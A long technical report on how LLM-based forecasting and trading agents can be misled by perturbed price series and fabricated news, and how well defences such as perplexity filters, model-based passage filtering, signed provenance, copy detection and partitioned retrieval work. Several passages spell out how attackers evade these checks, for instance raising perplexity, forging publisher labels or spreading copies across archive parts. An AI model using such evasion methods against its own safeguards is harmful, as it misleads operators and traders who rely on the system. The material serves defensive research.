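Some forecasters take only past numbers as input, and small changes to those numbers can make their forecasts worse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked three kinds of forecaster. TimeGPT was trained on a large collection of time series. LLMTime writes numbers out as text, which a general model such as GPT-4 continues. Time-LLM converts the numbers into a form that a language model can process. The attacker could submit series and see the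 resulting forecasts, but knew nothing about the forecaster's internal workings. The attacker could change each value by no more than 2% of the dataset's average.

The tests covered five datasets on electricity, traffic, weather and daily exchange rates. On one electricity dataset, the attack raised the average error of LLMTime with GPT-4 by 15%, compared with 5% for random noise of the same size. TimeGPT's error rose by only 3%. The attack pushed forecasts towards random noise, so the tests do not show that an attacker could use such changes to trigger a particular trade.

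Zeng and colleagues describe work on older neural networks, trained on stock data from 2006 to 2018, in which small changes spread over several time steps distorted both the predicted direction and the trading profit. But *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) describes research on attacks against financial series as still at an early stage.

A 2% change in a daily share price would pass most range checks, because real prices often move that far. A second vendor's prices would expose the change, unless the attacker had altered both feeds. The operator can also compare each new delivery of data with the stored history. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), earlier attacks generate separate changes for each stretch of data they alter. Larkmoor's closing price for 3 March might then differ between Monday's input and Tuesday's, which a simple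 comparison would reveal. The paper's own attack keeps its changes consistent over time, so the comparison would catch it only if the operator had already stored the genuine price.

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that needs no second source. Because these forecasters accept series of any length, the detector can split 480 hourly values, for example, into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered ones and have the forecaster make a separate forecast from each half. If the data is clean, the two forecasts should be similar. An attacker tunes the changes to work together across the full series, so they lose much of their combined effect when half of them are missing, and the two forecasts diverge.

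Ma and colleagues measured the similarity with the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion. They set the threshold from clean data alone, so the detector needed no examples of attacks. In one test with TimeGPT, the detector flagged any series that scored below 0.915. It wrongly flagged one of 66 clean series and missed two of 66 attacked ones. Across the main tests, on three forecasters and three energy datasets, the detector raised false alarms on 0% to 7% of clean series and missed 0% to 9% of attacked ones.

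The detector also missed only 1% of attacks when the attacker changed just 40% of the values. The operator can vary how the detector splits the series, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare. But the attacker in this test didn't try to make the shorter series consistent with one another, which an attacker who knew about the detector would probably try.

The only evidence for finance is one small test on the exchange rate between the U.S. and Australian dollars. Ma and colleagues set the threshold on 100 series and tested the detector on the other 139. The rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both 2.9%, or about four series each. This is encouraging, because exchange rates lack the daily cycle that makes electricity demand predictable. They did not test share prices. The detector also does not check whether the numbers are true, so if a faulty feed doubled every price, the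 forecasts from the two halves would still agree.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further by trying to repair suspicious data, again for energy forecasts. Its best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on every combination of dataset and attack. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detection, which flags values outside the range it predicts, never scored above 0.32, probably because small changes stay within that range.

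To repair a flagged series, the system finds a similar stretch of the same customer's clean history and uses it to decide how much to smooth the data. Under normal conditions, it classed 94% of flagged series as repairable, and 2% of repairs made the forecast noticeably worse. During rare events, it classed only 55% as repairable, and 10% of repairs made the forecast noticeably worse. A trading system's potential losses are often largest on unusual days, so its operator has good reason to hold a suspicious price until someone confirms it rather than replace it with an estimate.

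### Text that is too predictable

A detector for text can look for signs that a language model wrote it. One such sign is low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of one third, the perplexity would be 3, as though the model were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Text from a language model tends to score low because the model usually picks likely words.

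In tests by Lu and Zhang, fabricated articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that removed 5% of genuine articles also removed every fabricated one. When a different model calculated the perplexity, 92% of the fabricated articles were below the threshold.

This protection failed after a simple change in how the attacker generated the articles. Their median perplexity rose to 5.8, and the filter caught only 31% of them. The change did not make the articles less persuasive. Those that passed the filter raised 67% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above that level, close to the 74% without any filter.

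Zhang and Stadie found the same weakness with a different detector of machine-written text. It scored 226 of 230 fabricated articles about prediction-market questions within the range of genuine news. For articles about stocks, which a different model had written under stricter rules, the share was 56% to 75%, depending on the period. Zhang and Stadie did not select articles for their ability to pass the detector, so an attacker who did could expect to evade it more often.

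Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not separate false reports from true ones. A person wrote the false Emulex press release, and companies and news agencies can use language models to draft true reports.

### Asking a model whether a passage is fabricated

In passage filtering, a model judges each retrieved passage and removes those it considers fabricated. Commercial products such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails screen retrieved text, but mainly for injected instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant material. Zhang and Stadie applied the same approach to false news. The forecasting model read each of five passages separately, together with the forecast date, and judged whether it was fabricated. It then forecast from the passages that remained. In 5% of cases no passages remained, and the model forecast from the question alone.

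Models differ greatly in how readily they call a passage fabricated. In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie put the same question to four models:

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

GLM-5.3 Flash flagged the fewest genuine news passages but was the only model to miss any fabricated ones. The other three caught every fabricated passage but flagged between two fifths and two thirds of the genuine ones.

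The filter stopped the attack that used a single fabricated article. With the three inexpensive models, it removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles and cut the reversal rate on stock questions from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% that Zhang and Stadie measured for the same kind of system when the search had not found the article. When three of the five passages were fabricated articles, the reversal rate was 31% with the filter and 76% without it.

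The filter also removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine fresh articles (recent reports the system had not already retrieved). When nobody attacked, turning on the filter changed 27% of decisions. Running the undefended system a second time changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about nine percentage points. It made forecasts much more cautious. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% were still large enough and in the same direction with the filter on.

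Losing this news did not measurably reduce how often the forecasts got the direction right. But the undefended forecaster was right only about half the time, so its accuracy would be a poor measure of how much useful information the filter had removed. The harm would be easier to see for an operator whose profit depends on reacting to news before other traders do.

The percentages overstate the loss when several articles report the same news. If ten outlets report Larkmoor's quarterly results and the filter removes three of the reports, the forecaster still has the results. But the first report of an unexpected event has no duplicates, and the filter is probably more likely to discard that report because it removes fresh articles at a higher rate. An operator with its own archive can combine the filter with partitioned retrieval, in which several forecasting runs each read a separate part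 of the archive.

### Why most flagged passages are genuine

When fabricated passages are rare, even a filter with few false alarms flags mostly genuine ones, and passage filtering has many false alarms.

If one passage in 1,000 is fabricated, the filter will almost certainly flag it, but it will also flag 34.2% of the 999 genuine passages, or about 342. Only one of the 343 flagged passages, or about 0.3%, is therefore fabricated. At two minutes per passage, a person could take more than 11 hours to find it.

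The general formula is

P(fabricated | flagged) = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f),

where *b* is the share of all passages that are fabricated, *t* is the share of fabricated passages that the filter flags, and *f* is its false-positive rate. With these values of *t* and *f*, a flagged passage is more likely to be false than genuine only if more than a quarter of all passages are fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's tests with one fabricated passage among five, the share was 20%, and even there most flagged passages would have been genuine.

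Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than catching the last few fabricated passages. If *f* were 1%, the filter would flag about 11 passages in 1,000 instead of 343, and a person could check those in under half an hour. No filter that Zhang and Stadie tested came close to a 1% rate. For the same reason, Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at a fixed false-positive rate.

### The limit on reading one item alone

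A better model or a better prompt might reduce false alarms. Wang and Saxena argue, however, that there is a limit to what any detector can achieve if it reads a single item and nothing else. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A detector of this kind decides from the text alone, so it treats two identical texts in the same way.
2. A false report can have the same form as a true one, with the same style, the same level of detail and the same kind of source.
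3. Whether the report is true depends on what happened in the world, and the text itself does not settle that.
4. For reports of the same form, the detector can therefore catch more false ones only by flagging a comparable number of true ones.

The Larkmoor report is an extreme case. The sentence "Larkmoor's largest customer has cancelled its contract" could appear word for word in a true article or a false one, so a detector that flags the false version must also flag the true one.

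In general, false and true reports overlap only partly. Let *d* be the distance between the two groups of texts, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if no text could belong to both. For any detector that reads only the text,

t − f ≤ d.

If *d* is 0, the detector flags true and false reports at the same rate, so it does no better than flagging at random. The first and third premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the second and on how close *d* is to 0 in practice.

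Wang and Saxena's experiments give some support for the second premise. In one, a false report of a chief executive's arrest changed every decision. Removing either its named source or its urgent wording reduced the success rate to zero, although the claim stayed the same. Genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so a filter that blocked reports with these features would block genuine news too. This result comes from a single report about one stock, and the effect of such edits varied between reports.

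Zhang and Stadie's results suggest the opposite. When they told models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The fabricated articles must therefore have differed from the genuine ones in some way that the models could recognise. The yes-or-no test also showed a difference. The four models together flagged 98% of fabricated passages and 46% of genuine ones, so *d* was at least 0.52 for these articles.

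The 94% does not refute the argument, because the models could compare five passages instead of judging a single item, and they were told how many were false. They only had to find the most suspicious passage, whereas a filter has to decide how suspicious a passage must be to remove it, often when none of the passages it receives are false.

An operator could still use the idea by removing the most suspicious of the five passages from every forecast. If one passage in 1,000 were fabricated, about one forecast in 200 would contain a fabricated passage, and the other 199 would each lose a genuine one. On Zhang and Stadie's figures, this would discard 20% of genuine news, less than the 34% that their filter removed, and still catch 94% of fabricated articles. But the rule removes only one passage per forecast, so an attacker could defeat it by getting two fabricated articles into the same search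 results.

In a harder test of the filter, Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles to favour the attacker's direction. The filter removed 35% of the altered articles and 34% of genuine passages, so *t* and *f* were about equal, as expected from the argument about false reports that share the form of true ones. The altered articles were less effective than wholly invented ones, reversing 32% of opposing forecasts compared with 74%. The rate was still 32% with the filter turned on.

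## Checking where information comes from

A false report can read exactly like a true one, so a forecasting system also needs evidence from outside the text. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who published an item, when, and whether anyone has altered it since. Corroboration is confirmation of a claim by a second source that did not copy the first. An operator can check both before the forecasting model reads an item.

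### Labels, origins and truth

Suppose the false Larkmoor report arrives with a national newspaper's name in its publisher field. The name is only a source label, which anyone who prepares the record can type in. The report has an authenticated origin if the operator has confirmed, by a method that an outsider can't easily fake, that the newspaper published this exact text. Even then the claim may be false, because the newspaper could be wrong about the customer, as news organisations were about Emulex.

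A digital signature authenticates an origin in five steps:

1. The newspaper creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key with a certificate, in which a trusted organisation confirms that the key belongs to the newspaper.
2. For each article, the newspaper's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter.
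3. The software uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the signature with the article.
4. The operator's software computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature.
5. The operator's software also checks that the certificate is valid and names the newspaper.

If someone has changed the article or signed it with another key, the check fails. Forging a signature is computationally infeasible with current signing methods, according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026). But someone could produce valid signatures by stealing the key or taking over the newsroom's publishing system, as hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account. An attacker could also resend a genuine signed article from last year, so the system has to check the date inside the signed text.

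The best-known standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The standard attaches a manifest to a file, which is a signed set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's spread through cameras, Adobe's software and image generators. Publishers choose whether to use it, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, so a missing manifest leaves an item's origin unknown. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a reviewer has a concrete reason to investigate if the manifest and the content don't match.

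C2PA also guarantees less than its name suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) identifies only two security claims in the specifications: software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. Attackers can replace a manifest with one that contains altered statements, and legitimate publishers can sign misleading statements (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). So the operator has to check who signed an item as well as whether the signature is valid.

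The system can check a claim attributed to a company filing by looking up the filing's official identifier. Companies listed in the United States submit their filings to EDGAR, the SEC's public database, which gives each filing a unique number. If an article cites a Larkmoor filing, the system can use the number to fetch the document directly from the SEC, then check that it belongs to Larkmoor and contains the claim. The lookup is necessary because an attacker can copy a real number into a false article. A successful lookup shows that someone with access to Larkmoor's filing account submitted the document, but the company could still be mistaken or lying.

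Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims that the issuer has attested, for example through an EDGAR filing. They exclude posts that authors sign themselves, since an attacker can sign a false post with their own key. EDGAR already exists, but in October 2026 they wrote that this defence "needs infrastructure nobody has yet". An operator who buys news should therefore ask whether the vendor signs each article or only secures the connection to its server. A secure connection protects an article on its way from the vendor, but doesn't show where the vendor got it.

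### What an allow-list can do

An allow-list admits news only from publishers that the operator has approved. Lu and Zhang tested a list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, out of about 10,600. They repeated their five-article attack on the standard Qwen2.5-7B forecaster:

| Defence and publisher label | Average rise in the forecast | Low forecasts that crossed 50% |
|---|---|---|
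| No allow-list | 21.5 points | 74% |
| Allow-list, articles from obscure publishers | −0.4 points | 14% |
| Allow-list, articles with forged labels | 21.3 points | 77% |

The 14% is about what chance alone produces in this system, so the list completely stopped the articles from obscure publishers. When nobody attacked, the forecasts were no less accurate with the list (Brier score 0.248) than without it (0.250). But the protection disappeared when the same articles carried the names of approved publishers, because the list checked a field that the attacker could fill in.

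The accuracy result doesn't show whether the list removes useful news. This forecaster was inaccurate to begin with, so losing important news might hardly change its score. A small trade magazine on industrial sensors might be the first to report a real problem at Larkmoor, yet publish too rarely to make a list based on frequency. Frequency is also a poor guide to reliability. A press-release wire publishes constantly, and anyone who pays can use it. If the operator approves the wire, the system should still check which company issued each release.

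An allow-list works only if it relies on evidence that an attacker can't write, such as a valid signature from an approved publisher or a copy fetched from that publisher's own domain. Software outside the language model should do the checking, and a fixed rule should determine what happens when an item fails, because detecting a weak source isn't enough. Zhang and Stadie found that the AIA Forecaster's supervisor detected the fabricated article's weak sourcing but had no rule that let it act on this.

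### Whether models take the source into account

An operator might hope that the model will give less weight to a doubtful source on its own. Two experiments appear to disagree about this. Lu and Zhang put three kinds of publisher label on the same fabricated articles, and the forecasts barely differed. Wang and Saxena's false report of an arrest, by contrast, stopped working once they removed its named source. But the experiments differed in almost every respect:

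| | Lu and Zhang | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | The publisher label on five articles | A phrase inside one short report |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Output | A probability | An order to buy, sell or hold |
| Cases | 500 questions | One stock, five runs per wording |
| Result | Rises of 21.5 points (news agencies), 21.2 (obscure sites) and 21.4 (frequent publishers) | Success fell from 100% to 0% |

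Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores provenance, but the source label may never have reached it. Their system summarises each article before it forecasts, and in the prompt they published for this step, they ask for observations, data, predictions and analysis, but not for the publisher. They also left the articles themselves unchanged, including any quotes from officials and analysts.

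Wang and Saxena conclude that a trading agent is sensitive to signs of credibility that a forecaster ignores. However, the phrases they count as sources include "federal investigators" and "trading halt". A trading halt is an event, so removing the phrase takes away information as well as attribution. Because the agent has to choose one action, a small change in how it assesses the report can move the success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding that a report was unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80% but didn't eliminate it.

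Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, test more clearly whether models use source labels. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to a source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. So models can use a label they see when the claims are otherwise equally plausible. But when a claim from one social media account was repeated, all 13 models favoured it over a government agency's claim. Lu and Zhang's five articles all argued for the same answer, so repetition might have outweighed the label even if the forecaster had seen it.

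The two original results are therefore compatible. A source sometimes affects a model's output, but the effect depends on where the source appears and what else is in the input. An attacker controls the label, the quoted sources and the number of repetitions, so an operator can't rely on the model to judge where information comes from.

### Why copies don't count as confirmation

Several reports support a claim more strongly than one only if their authors found the information separately. The odds that a claim is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose that each independent report is *L* times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Then *k* independent reports change the odds as follows:

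odds after = odds before × *L*ᵏ.

Suppose the operator starts with a 10% probability that Larkmoor has lost its customer, and *L* is 3. One report raises the probability to 25%, and three independent reports raise it to 75%. Three copies of one report leave it at 25%, unless the editors who republished the story also checked it. The returns assumed earlier were −6% if the customer has left and +1.3% otherwise. At 25%, the forecast is about −0.5%, and the system places no order under the operator's rule. At 75%, it is about −4.2%, and the system sells. An attacker who can pass off copies as independent reports can therefore cause a sale that one report would not.

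Copies are common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many matching articles were missing from it. They classified 150 of the linked pairs:

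| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets had the same owner | 40 |
| One outlet licensed the story from another source | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced a press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| The articles shared only standard text, such as a login notice | 27 |

Search assistants can cite copies of the same evidence as separate support. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web pages that went back to the same original evidence. An operator who checks only whether an answer is right and has citations would miss this.

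Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They made up false claims about invented people, so the models had no knowledge of their own to draw on. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim as true:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
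| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, were much more likely to accept a claim after reading copies, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually believed a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note too strongly and rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted most claims from a single report with no note. All four models are much weaker than the best available in December 2026, but the results are a reason to remove copies before the model reads the evidence instead of describing them in the prompt.

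### Tracing reports to a common origin

A system can find copies by removing standard text, such as login notices, and then comparing short runs of words. Metales and colleagues divided the number of five-word sequences that two articles shared by the number of different sequences in the two articles combined. They linked articles that scored at least 0.6. This method found 92% of copies that were missing their agency credit, opening line and last third, but none of the 600 copies that language models had reworded.

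Reworded copies usually keep the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who investigates independently tends to add new ones. For a later report *r* and an earlier report *o*, Metales and colleagues therefore calculate

novelty = (names, figures and quotations in *r* but not in *o*) / (all names, figures and quotations in *r*).

A score below 0.4 marks *r* as a copy. This test detected between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles, depending on which model had rewritten them, and wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the rewriting model also invented details, the test detected 74%. It linked only 17% of pairs of ordinary news articles based on a shared source, because journalists who start from the same press release often add different names and figures.

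The test also doesn't compare what reports claim about those names and figures. A report that Larkmoor denies losing its customer might contain the same names and figures as the false story, so the system would class it as a copy. If the filter then passed only the earliest report in each group to the model, it would remove the best evidence against the attack. An operator should therefore check for contradictions before discarding any reports.

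Metales and colleagues tried the whole method on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. The table shows the share of false claims that phi4 accepted:

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group shown |
|---|---|---|
| Close copies | 57% | 9% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that coordinated without copying | 62% | 61% |

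The result for close copies is too favourable because those articles were selected using the same text comparison. Removing copies lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied more on repetition.

An attacker who runs several websites can publish a different article on each, as in the last row, and nothing in the wording will connect them. Metales and colleagues recommend also checking agency credits, ownership records, publication times and shared errors. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to judge how well an answer uses its sources, including whether those sources are independent. It chose the correct grade out of seven in 84% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38% before training. But a model that reads only the retrieved pages could not discover that two websites secretly have the same owner.

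A simple rule requiring two separate origins does not solve the problem. In the test on real articles, it accepted 99% of the coordinated false claims and only 50% of the true ones, because half of the true claims had a single origin. Missed copies also weaken the rule, because a missed copy counts as a second source. If a detector misses 8% of copies at random, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

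Developers of trading systems have been slow to adopt either kind of check. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that combined source provenance with corroboration across sources.

### The cost of waiting

Every genuine scoop is unconfirmed at first. If the system waits for a second reporter to check Larkmoor's news before using it, other traders may move the price first. Wang and Saxena estimate that tradable news stays useful for seconds to minutes, and point out that genuine early rumours also lack attestation from the issuer.

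The operator can compare the two possible losses. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *g* the profit that waiting gives up if it is true, and *l* the loss that waiting avoids if it is false. Waiting is better when (1 − *p*)*l* is greater than *pg*, or

*p* < *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose that waiting an hour would forgo a 2% gain if the Larkmoor report is true and avoid a 3% loss if it is false. The system should wait unless it is at least 60% confident that the report is true. If waiting would forgo only a 0.5% gain, the threshold rises to about 86%. An investor who intends to hold shares for months therefore has more reason to wait than a trader who depends on speed.

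Wang and Saxena's most effective false reports concerned events such as arrests, resignations and regulatory decisions, which the company or an authority can often confirm or deny. A system can check those sources instead of waiting for another newspaper to report the event. A report they haven't confirmed may still be true, since an official filing may appear days later.

### What to record for an auditor

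Provenance checks are also useful after a bad forecast, but only if the system has kept the results. It should start recording when an item arrives, before the model summarises it, and give the item an identifier that stays with it all the way to the order. For Larkmoor, the log could look like this:

| Stage | What the system records | What an auditor could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Original text, hash, feed, arrival time, publisher label and results of origin checks | The newspaper named in the label never published the report |
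| Grouping | Items linked as copies, and the reason for each link | Four apparent confirmations came from one article |
| Retrieval and summary | Identifiers of the items behind each passage and bullet point | The main reason for the forecast came from the false report |
| Memory | Time of each saved note and the items it relies on | The next week's forecast used the same claim |
| Order | Forecast, evidence, trading rule and any human approval | The false report led to the sale of 300 shares |

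The model's own explanation can't replace these records, because it may not reflect what changed the forecast. Ren and colleagues rank such explanations as the weakest kind of audit evidence, below records from outside the agent's control, such as a broker's statement. They recommend that auditors use only records the agent can't change. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

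Ren and colleagues point out that OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, has no field for when a financial input became available. They also cite a test on failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Identifiers linking each item to the notes and forecasts based on it would let an auditor trace its effects more directly. If the newspaper later disowned the Larkmoor report, the operator could search for its identifier and find every forecast, saved note and order that had relied on it.

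## Using several forecasters and verifiers

Some false reports will pass every check on their text and origin. An operator can limit their influence by combining the answers of several forecasters, which may be separate runs of one model or different models. The operator can also have a verifier, a separate model or program, check each forecast before the system acts on it. Both methods require the forecasters and verifiers to be independent, so that a false report that misleads one does not also mislead the rest.

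### Repeating a forecast on the same evidence

Taking the median of repeated forecasts reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove an error that every run makes. When Zhang and Stadie compared the medians of two sets of eight runs with no attack, only 9% of decisions differed, about half the rate for single forecasts. But when all eight runs read the same fabricated article, the median reversed in 82% of cases, about as often as a single forecast from the same kind of system (78%).

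Averaging the forecasts of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents also added little protection. When placed in the evidence, the article changed 60% of decisions by a single-retrieval forecaster, 39% of those by individual AIA agents and 34% of the system's final decisions. Most of the improvement therefore came before the averaging, from each agent reading more genuine news. With Grok 4.20 as the model, this advantage almost disappeared. The article reversed 96% of the AIA Forecaster's opposing forecasts and 97% of those from a single call to Grok 4.20.

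Voting can even make an attack more effective. Suppose three models read the same false report, and each independently has an 80% chance of following it. The chance that at least two of them follow it is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90%. A majority vote amplifies whatever each voter is more likely to do, so it helps only when most voters would resist the report. All five models in Zhang and Stadie's tests followed the article in about 75% of cases or more. An operator who wants protection from a vote therefore has to keep the false report away from most of the voters.

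### How partitioned retrieval limits a false report

Partitioned retrieval does this by dividing the archive before any search begins. The idea comes from RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024. In Zhang and Stadie's version, a hash of each passage's identifier assigns the passage to one of eight parts, effectively at random. Each of eight runs searches a different part and makes a forecast, so a false passage can reach only one run. The system reports the median forecast.

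The median then stays within known limits as long as no more than three runs are corrupted, meaning that they have read a false report. Put the eight forecasts in order, from x₁ (the lowest) to x₈ (the highest). The median is

(x₄ + x₅) / 2.

If at most three runs are corrupted, at most three forecasts can be lower than the lowest clean one, so x₄ and x₅ must both be at least as high as the lowest clean forecast. By the same reasoning, neither can be higher than the highest clean forecast, so the median lies within the range of the clean forecasts, however extreme the corrupted ones are. With four corrupted runs, x₄ can be a corrupted forecast, and an attacker can pull the median down as far as they like by lowering it.

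For Larkmoor, suppose that every run that reads the false report forecasts −6%:

| Corrupted runs | Forecasts in order (%) | Median | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 | +1.3% | Buy 100 shares |
| 1 | −6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 | +1.05% | Buy 100 shares |
| 3 | −6, −6, −6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.9 | +0.35% | None |
| 4 | −6, −6, −6, −6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 | −2.9% | Sell 300 shares |

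With three corrupted runs, the median is still within the clean range, but the system cancels its purchase. The bound limits how far the forecast can move but does not guarantee the same decision. If the clean forecasts disagree about direction, even one corrupted run can reverse the sign of the median. For example, if five runs forecast a rise and three forecast a fall, corrupting one of the five can leave four of each, and the median can then be positive or negative.

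However many runs the system uses, it can tolerate corruption in fewer than half of them. A ninth run would raise that limit from three corrupted runs to four.

### What happens when the attacker publishes copies

An attacker can try to reach more parts by publishing several versions of the story. If *m* copies fall at random into *n* parts, the expected number of parts with at least one copy is

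n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ).

With eight parts, four copies reach 3.3 parts on average and sixteen reach 7.1. Four copies reach four different parts 41% of the time, and eight copies reach at least four parts 98% of the time.

A copy in the archive can do harm only if the run that searches that copy's part of the archive retrieves it. The table compares these calculations with Zhang and Stadie's measurements for partitioned retrieval when the system searched as usual. The invented articles described the same event from different angles, while the altered articles paraphrased a genuine article with one fact changed.

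| Attack | Parts with a copy (expected) | Runs that read a copy (measured) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 1.0 | 1.1 | 15% |
| 4 invented articles | 3.3 | 2.9 | 38% |
| 1 altered article | 1.0 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 4 altered articles | 3.3 | 2.4 | 17% |
| 8 altered articles | 5.3 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 16 altered articles | 7.1 | 5.4 | 26% |

Partitioned retrieval almost stopped the attack with one article, given that about 9% of forecasts reverse by chance in an ensemble of eight runs. It did not stop the attack with four invented articles, which reversed 38% of forecasts, compared with 33% on the same questions when all eight runs searched the whole archive. The test had only about 30 questions, too few to show which system is worse.

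The figure was 38% even though an average of only 2.9 runs had read a copy, because copies reached four or more runs on some questions, and fewer were enough where the clean forecasts were already divided. The altered articles did less damage because they are less persuasive to a model that reads them.

In the table, the single invented article reached 1.1 runs on average, which should not be possible if each article stays in one part. A likely reason is that the system splits articles into passages of about 220 words and assigns each passage separately. The fabricated stock articles were 300 to 500 words long, so some probably had passages in two parts. An operator could prevent this by assigning each whole article to one part, or go further and assign every traceable group of copies to one part.

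Using more parts also increases the number of copies an attacker needs. Reaching half of the parts on average takes between five and six copies with eight parts and about 69 with a hundred. But the archive holds only a few dozen genuine items about Larkmoor, so each run would have only a handful of them with eight parts, and most runs would have none with a hundred.

Partitioned retrieval has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% when Zhang and Stadie repeated the eight undivided runs. It also reduced the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third, because an exclusive true report is confined to one part just like a false one. Each question requires eight searches and eight forecasts. The operator must also control the archive, so a system that searches the open web through someone else's index cannot use this defence.

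### Making a separate forecast from each article

Lu and Zhang tested a related method, isolate-then-aggregate forecasting, which divides the evidence after the search. Their system made one forecast from each retrieved article it judged relevant, plus one with no article, and reported the median. The method does not require control of the archive, so a system that searches the web could also use it.

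With one fabricated article, 18% of the low forecasts crossed 50%, compared with 56% without the defence. Chance alone accounts for about 12%. With five articles, 52% crossed, compared with 74% without the defence. Each question usually had about seven forecasts, so four corrupted ones made a majority. On average, about four of the five fabricated articles passed the relevance rating.

The two methods therefore fail in similar ways, but an attacker has to spread copies across half the archive's parts to defeat partitioned retrieval. In isolate-then-aggregate forecasting, the copies only have to outnumber the genuine articles that survive the search and the relevance rating. This can be easy when a company has little coverage, as Larkmoor does.

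Isolation also improved Lu and Zhang's forecasts when nobody attacked, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Reading one article at a time removed the small models' bias towards higher probabilities. A stronger model without this bias might lose accuracy, because no single forecast could combine facts from two articles, such as a large order for Larkmoor's sensors and a shortage of the parts needed to make them.

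### Chains, aggregators and debates

Many trading systems divide the work among agents with different roles. In October 2026 Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single agent, always with the same trading policy at the end:

- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- In the aggregator design, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, its price indicators and market sentiment. An aggregator weighs their reports and passes its assessment to the trader.
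- In the debate, three analysts make their own assessments and then exchange views over two rounds. The trader reads the whole discussion.

The table shows how often false information changed the trader's action:

| False information | One agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selective evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
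| Fabricated indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Claimed agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
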